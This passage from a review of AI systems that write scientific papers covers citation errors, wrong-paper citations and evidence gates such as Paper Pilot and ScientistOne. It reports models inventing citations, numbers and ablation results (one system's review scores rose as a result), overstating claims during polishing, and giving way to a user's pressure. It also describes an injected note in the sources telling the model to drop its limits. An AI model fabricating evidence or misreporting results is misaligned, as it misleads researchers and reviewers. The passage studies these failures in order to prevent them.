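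Search tools also do not ensure that every detail of a reference is right. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) reports that fully correct entries were still uncommon when three leading models were tested with web search turned on. Sometimes the author, title and venue were all wrong, which suggests that the model had substituted another work. In other cases, only one field was wrong. Copying the entry from a database avoids most of these mistakes, but databases have errors too. Fischer and colleagues stopped using one major source to repair author lists after it returned the wrong authors for 3 of 16 test records.

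### Real references that do not support the claim

*OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) measured separately whether cited sources exist and whether they support the claims they are cited for. Three open-weight models tried to answer unsolved biomedical questions using ten research tools, including PubMed and a register of clinical trials. Only 0.7% of their 4,863 citations were to sources that did not exist. A language model then read the title and abstract of each real source and judged whether it supported the claim.

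| Model | Real citations judged | Supported | Partly supported | Not supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 3,342 | 41.2% | 45.8% | 13.1% |
| Qwen3.6 | 1,210 | 29.8% | 49.9% | 20.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 97 | 4.1% | 39.2% | 56.7% |
| All | 4,649 | 37.4% | 46.7% | 15.9% |

Jeong calls the unsupported cases "wrong-paper" citations. In one, a model wrote that a COVID-19 vaccine remained about 91% effective against symptomatic disease. The figure was roughly right, and the model named the correct trial. But the identifier led to an ophthalmology study that never mentions a vaccine, so checking only that the cited paper exists would not have caught the error.

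The measured rate of unsupported citations depends on the judge. GLM-5.1 gave the verdicts in the table, including those on its own citations, while Claude Opus 4.7 found only 10.6% unsupported. A few checks by non-expert humans also flagged fewer cases than the AI judges did. A second check of 149 citations against the full text gave a similar rate of 16.1%, even though a judge that reads only abstracts could miss supporting evidence and be too strict. Biomedical experts have not yet checked the verdicts.

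The questions were also unusually hard because nobody knows the answers, so the rates may not apply to an ordinary related-work section. However, *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) cites a test with a similar result, in which about 30% of GPT-4o's statements lacked support from their sources, even with web search. It also cites evidence that whether a model attaches a citation is separate from whether it took the statement from that source, so it can write a sentence from memory and add a reference that only looks suitable.

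Agents with search tools may not use them. On a harder set of questions in OpenBioRQ, GLM-5.1 answered without searching in 65% of cases and DeepSeek-V4 in 62%. A fixed search step, such as PaperOrchestra's, avoids this problem because the system always runs it before writing.

### Whether reading the sources helps

Fischer and colleagues tested their assistant, Munin, on 199 questions about biology papers in its collection. With the model Qwen3.8-27B, they compared answers from memory, answers based on five automatically retrieved documents, and answers from the full system, which could search repeatedly and read whole papers.

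| Method | Correct, all questions | Declined to answer | Correct, questions attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 39% | 4% | 40% |
| Five retrieved documents | 21% | 50% | 42% |
| Full system | 87% | 8% | 95% |

Adding five documents roughly halved the number of correct answers, mainly because the model declined to answer much more often. When it did answer, it was about as accurate as before. The full system did far better on both measures. Some of its advantage came from outside sources, since its accuracy fell to 66% when it could use only the local collection. The questions had known answers, so the test shows that reading can help a model find facts, but not how accurately the model would cite them in a paper.

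Munin's reading agent must quote the sentence that supports its answer or report that it found none. When the researchers removed the source papers from the collection, the system declined to answer about nine in ten of the questions it had previously answered correctly with the same model. But in a separate test, the agent quoted a real sentence and misinterpreted it in about 9% of positive answers.

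PaperOrchestra's writer is given only abstracts, which rarely contain enough detail to support a statement about a method's settings or weaknesses. ScientistOne reads full papers, but its check of the finished draft compares each cited statement only with the cited paper's abstract. Meng and colleagues say that confirming that a reference exists is "far from sufficient" and leave a check against the full text to future work. Munin's reports record whether the system read the full text, the abstract or only a search snippet for each citation, so readers at least know which citations to treat with caution.

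Wehr and colleagues' psychology manuscripts contained errors of interpretation despite a careful literature search, and verified references could not prevent them. Expert reviewers praised the manuscripts' thorough use of the literature, but one manuscript applied a theory of visual working memory to unrelated tasks, and another made a false claim about a debate in the field. A manuscript also presented a link between mental imagery and the precision of memory as new, without mentioning related research.

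### What published work cannot supply

A literature search can reveal that an experiment is missing, but it cannot provide the result. The psychology system used expected effect sizes from published research to calculate how many participants each study needed, and its figure for the third was 566. But all three studies used the same 288 people, and only 277 of them supplied usable data. The system then reported negligible relationships from about half the required sample, and citing more papers would not have made that result more precise.

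Similarly, ScientistOne's literature stage identifies baselines for comparison, but one of the AI reviewer's most frequent complaints about papers in the audit was that they lacked comparisons with published methods. To make such a comparison, the system has to implement the published method and run it on the same task. A score copied from a paper may come from different data or hardware, so comparing it with a new result can be misleading even if the citation is correct.

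Retrieved papers can be wrong. Searches by title can find papers with invented results, and false references already in the literature can misdirect a search. If a pipeline accurately reports an unsound result, its citation is supported, but it may still plan the wrong experiment. Reading more widely sometimes helps. For example, one of the psychology manuscripts discussed a recent failed attempt to replicate important earlier findings, which a system working from older sources might have missed.

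### Filling out a thin idea

Researchers often start with a few notes, and searching the literature early enough can improve them. A search can show that someone has already tried the idea, turn up a stronger baseline or identify a possible confounding factor. In the invented example of the text classifier, earlier papers might show that longer training alone often raises accuracy. The researcher could then train the standard classifier for longer to find out whether the word filter helped.

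Papers retrieved after the experiments are over can only change how the project is presented. Suppose several of them report that word filters improve accuracy by one or two percentage points. The draft can legitimately cite this as a finding about other classifiers. But if it says that the new filter accounts for a similar amount of the project's improvement from 81.2% to 83.9%, it presents other people's results as evidence from an ablation that nobody ran. The citations would make that claim more convincing and its lack of support harder to notice.

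PaperOrchestra compared drafts written from sparse and dense idea summaries, and its results show that a literature search can hide how detailed the summary was. AI judges preferred the literature reviews from sparse summaries in 32% to 40% of comparisons and those from dense summaries in 28% to 39%, so the two were about equal. For the whole paper, they clearly preferred drafts from dense summaries. A reader who saw only the introduction and related work could therefore tell little about how much detail the writer had been given about the method.

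The trial did not test whether literature could fill the gaps in the method, because its instructions made the supplied materials the only source for the research. In *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation*, the longer overviews that reduced errors contained facts about the project, such as its design and settings. The trial's rule is sensible because, for new research, those facts exist only in the researcher's code, records and memory. Published papers can suggest a typical learning rate, but putting it in the methods section would still be guessing what the researcher used.

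## Trials of evidence checks that control what may be written

A writing system that searches the literature can still guess facts about the project itself. An evidence gate is a rule that keeps a claim out of the draft until the system finds evidence for it in the inputs.

Most gates work in a similar order. The system lists its inputs and planned claims, then links each claim to specific evidence, such as a line in a log, a result file or a cited paper. It adds a claim to the draft if the evidence is sufficient, and weakens the claim if it goes further than the evidence. If evidence is missing, the system inserts a placeholder where the paper needs that evidence and otherwise drops the claim.

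*Autonomous LLM-Driven Research from Data to Human-Verifiable Research Papers* (Ifargan, Hafner and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example, data-to-paper, a system that analyses datasets, writes up the results and links numbers in the finished paper to the code that produced them. For simple research goals, about 80–90% of the papers it wrote without human help had no major errors, but harder goals needed human guidance. This rate is for the whole system, so it does not measure how many errors the links prevented.

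### Paper Pilot's rules

*Paper Pilot*, published in August 2026 by three researchers at the University of Alabama in Huntsville, sets out unusually detailed rules for a gate. The system is a long set of instructions for a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. It writes one section at a time, and before each section it sorts the inputs into four groups:

- **Available:** The draft can use this information directly.
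- **Missing:** The draft gets a placeholder.
- **Ambiguous:** The system asks the researcher what the information means.
- **Conflicting:** The researcher decides which version is right, and the system may not choose for itself.

Drafting stops if a section is missing essential information that a placeholder cannot safely replace. An outline fails if it introduces a method, result or comparison that the inputs do not support. A draft fails if it contains an invented citation, an unverified method or an unmarked assumption.

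After drafting, the system labels each claim as a grounded fact, an inference, an assumption or a placeholder. It also records the claim's exact wording, the evidence for it, its revision history and whether a person has approved it. A claim cannot pass without an evidence entry, which can be a DOI, a file path or a run identifier.

The researcher in charge, called the manuscript owner, must approve the work at eight points, from the choice of topic to the final release. AI reviewers may comment, but only the owner can decide whether the science is valid, the methods are adequate, the evidence is sufficient and the paper is ready. If a revision adds a number or strengthens a conclusion, the system must check the changed text again.

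Nothing in an ordinary chatbot enforces these rules. The developers acknowledge that the current version relies on the instructions and the owner's discipline, and they propose separate software that would block unapproved claims. They used the system to write their own paper and released its claim records. This shows that a team can follow the procedure, but not how many errors it prevents.

### The citation test with and without the gate

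The developers' main test covers only citations. A model received four real papers and had to write a related-work section of about 600 words on six subtopics. The instructions required at least one citation for each subtopic, but none of the papers covered the last two, so the model could not honestly meet the requirement.

Two OpenAI models wrote 90 drafts on three topics, 45 with the gate and 45 without. Without the gate, the models could cite any literature they knew. With it, they could cite only the four supplied papers, could not invent anything, and had to insert a placeholder where those papers offered no support. A program then looked up every cited identifier on arXiv and checked the citation's authors and year against the record, so the scores did not depend on an AI judge.

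| Model | Gate | Fabricated citations | Unsupported subtopics marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | No | 0 of 120 | 0 of 60 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Yes | 0 of 108 | 58 of 60 |
| GPT-5.2 | No | 34 of 135 (25.2%) | 0 of 30 |
| GPT-5.2 | Yes | 0 of 60 | 30 of 30 |

With the gate, the models produced no fabricated citations among 168 and marked 88 of the 90 unsupported subtopics. Without it, they marked none. GPT-4o-mini fabricated no citations even without the gate, but it covered all 60 unsupported subtopics in confident prose with no citations, so a count of fabricated citations would have missed all of them.

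Seven of GPT-5.2's 34 fabricated citations had identifiers that did not exist. The other 27 had real identifiers that belonged to papers with different authors or dates. Some of these could be real works cited with the wrong identifier, although the developers checked five by hand and judged all five fabricated.

The test is good evidence that these two models can follow the rules in a short task. It does not show which rule mattered most, because the gated instructions combined limits on sources, a ban on invention and the option of using placeholders. A ban alone did not stop Jr. AI Scientist from inventing experiments, so letting a model mark a gap with a placeholder may be important. The scoring also did not cover whether the four supplied papers supported the sentences that cited them.

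### Missing numbers, polishing and pressure

A second test applied the same approach to results, but the developers call it preliminary because the data were synthetic. Each model received a small table of results and had to report five findings, two of which required a number that the table did not contain, such as a p-value or a processing time. Without the gate, GPT-4o-mini invented a number in all 60 such cases and GPT-5.2 in 22 of 30. With the gate, GPT-4o-mini invented one in 16 of 60, while GPT-5.2 invented none and marked all 30 gaps. GPT-4o-mini therefore followed the rules much less reliably for results than for citations, and invented results are harder for readers to detect.

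Another preliminary test gave models a cautious paragraph that its data supported and asked them to make it "more polished and compelling for a top-tier journal". Without the gate, all 45 revisions strengthened the claims in some way. With it, 28 of 45 (62%) did. The gated revisions added no superlatives but still removed 40 cautious phrases, compared with 151 without the gate. A system that checks only the first draft could therefore lose much of the benefit during revision.

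The last test examined whether the models would bypass the gate under pressure. In one version, a note hidden among the supplied papers said that the limit on sources no longer applied. Neither model obeyed it. In another version, the user replied to the first draft that the editor would not accept placeholders and wanted real citations. GPT-4o-mini then supplied a fabricated or forbidden citation for 26 of 36 unsupported subtopics, while GPT-5.2 did so for 2 of 24. GPT-5.2 usually refused and asked for at least one suitable paper on each unsupported subtopic.

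### ScientistOne's checks before and after drafting

The ScientistOne system uses software for some of its checks, so it depends less on a model's willingness to obey. Meng and colleagues describe a writing stage with six steps:

1. **Tagged narrative:** A language model reads the literature notes, log, scores and code, and writes an outline of the paper's argument. It attaches a tag to every factual claim, pointing to a log line, score file, ablation result or reference.
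2. **Fixed checks:** Software confirms that every tagged item exists and that the main score matches the best run. It labels each baseline as verified or estimated, and each claim as supported, partly supported or unsupported.
3. **Critic:** A language model looks for problems that fixed rules would miss, such as exaggerated claims, contradictions and unfair baselines.
4. **Repair:** A language model corrects the narrative, and drops or softens unsupported claims. The system repeats the checks and repairs for up to two rounds, and abandons the paper if too few claims have support.
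5. **Composition:** Separate writing agents turn the narrative into sections, using the verified numbers and named baselines.
6. **Final claim check:** The system checks the new text against the tagged evidence, because paraphrasing can introduce fresh errors. It then rewrites or removes the sentences that fail.

Meng and colleagues did not test the system with any one of these steps removed, so each step's separate effect is unmeasured. The closest figure is for the final check's test of numbers, which accepted 627 of 639 numerical claims in 15 papers (98.1%). The researchers read the 12 rejected claims and judged that only two to four were real mismatches. The others included "80GB GPU", a hardware description that the software mistook for an experimental result.

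The test allows the paper and the log to differ by up to 5%, which is generous for many machine learning results. In the invented example from the opening section, the two classifiers' accuracies of 81.2% and 83.9% differ by about 3%. If a draft gave the standard classifier's accuracy as 83.9% and tagged the log line that records the correct 81.2%, the check could accept the sentence. The main scores have better support, because all 12 that the separate audit could test were reproducible under a stricter limit.

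Descriptions of methods are harder to check. The final check looks for overlap between the paper's wording and that of the tagged part of the log. One ScientistOne paper still described a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" whose search was guided by a language model, although the submitted program was an ordinary routing method that never called a language model. ScientistOne had used a language model to guide its search for the program, so the writer may have confused how the program was found with what it did. Comparing the description with the code would be a better test than comparing it with the log's wording.

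The check also missed vague exaggeration. Three papers on the same problem received review scores of 1, 3 and 8 out of 10. Meng and colleagues attribute the low scores to claims such as "near-optimal", which contain no number for the check to compare with a file.

### Evidence graphs, reconciliation and source maps

*EviGraph* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that starts checking long before the writing stage. It stores the project as a graph, a set of records joined by labelled links. The main chain runs from a hypothesis to an experiment that tests it, then to a finding from that experiment and a claim that the finding supports. The system may start writing only when every claim it intends to keep has a valid chain. If it cannot do this within its budget, it reports the project as incomplete.

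Unlike a system that only writes, EviGraph can fix a gap in the evidence by doing more research. In one project, a hypothesis about a model's attention patterns did not address the stated research problem, overcomplicated classifiers. The experiment had run successfully, so a system that checked only for completed steps would have moved on. EviGraph replaced the hypothesis and redid the experiment, finding and claim that depended on it. A negative result can also pass the evidence check if the paper reports it as negative.

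Ren and colleagues compared EviGraph with two other research systems that used the same language model. They measured the share of claims in the finished papers that the project's records supported and the share of reported experimental values that matched those records.

| System | Claims supported | Values matching the records |
|---|---|---|
| EviGraph | 37.9% | 87.7% |
| AutoResearchClaw | 27.0% | 53.0% |
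| NanoResearch | 14.4% | 96.2% |

EviGraph had the highest share of supported claims. Its gate requires evidence for every claim, but more than 60% of its claims still lacked traceable support. The researchers explain that their software extracted broad and implied claims, which are hard to link to evidence, so the measured share of supported claims may be too low. Even so, about one in eight experimental values did not match the records. A valid graph evidently does not guarantee that the paper's claims are supported, because the writer can add or change claims while turning the graph into prose.

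NanoResearch had the most accurate numbers but the lowest share of supported claims. A gate that checks only numbers could therefore approve a paper whose conclusions have little support.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of EviGraph's gate, since the three systems differ in many other ways. Ren and colleagues chose not to remove components one at a time because the components all depend on the shared graph, which would make the results hard to interpret. They could still have tested the gate by keeping the graph and letting the system write before the graph was valid.

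A gate can also fail because its records are out of date. *Camyla* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for research on medical image segmentation, which means outlining organs or diseased tissue in scans. The system starts from a written proposal, but its coding agents often simplify or replace parts of the method during testing. In one trial, the plan was to divide an image according to its complexity, but an agent used a fixed grid instead. A methods section written from the original proposal could therefore describe a method that the agents had not implemented.

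Before writing, Camyla compares the proposal with the code of the best version, looks for parts that the agents left out, added or changed, and produces a corrected description of the method. This addresses a common cause of mismatches between papers and code, but Gao and colleagues did not test the system without this step. Their ablations removed parts of the experimental search, and their reviews of the finished papers judged quality, not agreement with the code.

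*The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system from Sakana AI, the company behind the AI Scientist. Its writing agent must produce a map from claims to sources along with the paper. Software checks the links, and a separate audit agent compares numbers and conclusions with the original evidence after each revision. The audit agent works on a read-only copy, so it cannot change the evidence to fit the text. The writing agent may use the system's project summary only for interpretation and must take numbers from the result files.

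| System | What the check requires | Comparison without the check |
|---|---|---|
| Paper Pilot | Evidence and human approval for every claim | Yes, for short drafts with a condensed set of rules, but not for human approval |
| ScientistOne | A tag linking each claim to its evidence | None |
| EviGraph | A valid chain from hypothesis to claim | None, only comparisons with other systems |
| Camyla | A method description that matches the final code | None, since the ablations cover only the experimental search |
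| Agentic Scientist | A map from claims to sources and an audit of the draft | Ablations presented as evidence for the system's coordination of agents in general |

### The invented log at the gate

The invented classifier log from the opening section can show how a gate works. Suppose the researcher's idea summary also mentions "a gain of about four points".

Under Paper Pilot's rules, the two accuracies and the single seed count as available, and the ablation counts as missing. Whether the accuracies come from validation or test data is ambiguous, because the log does not show it. The gain in the idea summary conflicts with the log, because it is larger than the logged difference of 2.7 percentage points. The researcher checks the log and confirms the 2.7 points.

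| Intended claim | Decision |
|---|---|
| The new classifier reached 83.9% and the standard one 81.2% | Write |
| The new classifier is more accurate | Weaken to a difference in one run on one dataset |
| The word filter improves accuracy | Mark the missing ablation |
| The gain holds on other datasets | Drop |

The resulting draft could read:

> On this dataset, the new classifier reached 83.9% accuracy and the standard classifier 81.2%, a difference of 2.7 percentage points. [CONFIRM: validation or test data?] Each figure comes from one run with the same random seed. The new classifier adds a word filter and trains for longer, so this comparison cannot show how much either change contributed. [MISSING: accuracy with the longer training schedule but without the word filter.]

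The researcher can now run the missing experiment and replace the second placeholder with its result. If there is no time, the researcher can delete the placeholder and keep the sentence before it, which states the limitation. The draft cannot include the invented ablation result of 82.3%, because no run produced it.

### Good records of a poor experiment

Like an audit of a finished paper, an evidence gate can approve an accurate account of a badly designed study. Meng and colleagues acknowledge this limit, saying that their checks cover "structural integrity, not scientific correctness or novelty". Paper Pilot leaves judgement of the science to the manuscript owner, who knows the subject but may be attached to the idea. EviGraph checks whether each experiment can test its hypothesis. The Agentic Scientist runs baselines and ablations before writing, with each ablation designed to isolate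 one change.

These additions help only if the system's own judgement is good. In the EviGraph project about attention patterns, the system chose between two groups of hypotheses after testing each on just ten news articles. If the measure was accuracy, one extra correct answer would have changed the score by ten percentage points. The choice could easily have been due to chance, even though the system recorded it carefully.

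### When the checker repeats the writer's mistakes

A language model that misreads a log while writing may misread it the same way while checking. In the experiments above, ScientistOne used Gemini 3.1 Pro throughout, and EviGraph used one Qwen model. Evidence from code audits suggests a model from another company can be better at finding such errors.

*Paper Pilot* acknowledges that if one model writes a claim and another approves it, the claim may look reviewed although no person has taken responsibility for it. The developers therefore give the final decision to a human owner, but they have not measured how many false claims owners catch or how long the checking takes. An owner with hundreds of claim records to check may start approving them without looking closely.

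Fixed software checks do not interpret text the way a language model does, which is a good reason to use them for numbers and file links. But in ScientistOne, a language model chooses the tags that the software checks, so a wrong tag can still lead to a wrong approval. The separate auditor in the Agentic Scientist may catch such a mistake, especially if it reads the original files and not only those the writer cited. Comparing a paper with the records cannot expose a false result that a person typed into the log.

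### Whether visible gaps lower review scores

A paper with obvious gaps may score lower in review than one that hides them. Jr. AI Scientist's review scores rose when it invented missing ablations, but none of the trials described here compared review scores for papers with and without marked gaps.

Some evidence suggests that honest papers need not score worse in review. An AI reviewer gave ScientistOne's papers an average of 4.5 out of 10, compared with 3.4 for the next best system in the same audit, and accepted 6 of 15 instead of 2. Meng and colleagues credit the final claim check with removing statements that contradicted a paper's own data, such as a claim of "sub-millisecond latency" beside a table that gave 7.9 milliseconds. However, the systems differed in other ways, and ScientistOne usually removes unsupported claims instead of marking them.

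PaperOrchestra's early tests showed that an AI reviewer may reward a paper for stating a limitation clearly, although a person might still reject the paper because a comparison is missing.

Paper Pilot's placeholders are mainly for the researcher, who must resolve or explicitly accept them before the final release. Reviewers would normally see an ordinary sentence about a limitation instead. This makes the placeholders less likely to lower the review score, but it puts more pressure on the researcher and the model to fill every gap. The test with the demanding editor shows that, under such pressure, a weaker model can fill gaps without evidence.

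### True claims that a gate removes

A strict gate can make a paper less informative. In the citation test, GPT-5.2's 135 citations without the gate included the 34 fabrications and 41 real papers from outside the supplied set. With the gate, it cited only the supplied papers. Some of the 41 excluded papers may have been useful, although nobody checked whether they supported the text.

The problem could be worse for numbers. A gate that deleted every number Alfaqeeh and colleagues' tracing program could not certify would remove a large share of the true ones. ScientistOne automatically drops any claim with a faulty tag, so a formatting mistake could also remove a true claim.

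Most designers say a failed check should not always lead to deletion. EviGraph's writer can narrow a claim, and Paper Pilot can request evidence from the owner or leave a placeholder. In the citation test, a researcher could have looked up the 41 papers, read the useful ones and added them to the approved set. This takes time, but it recovers true claims without accepting invented ones.
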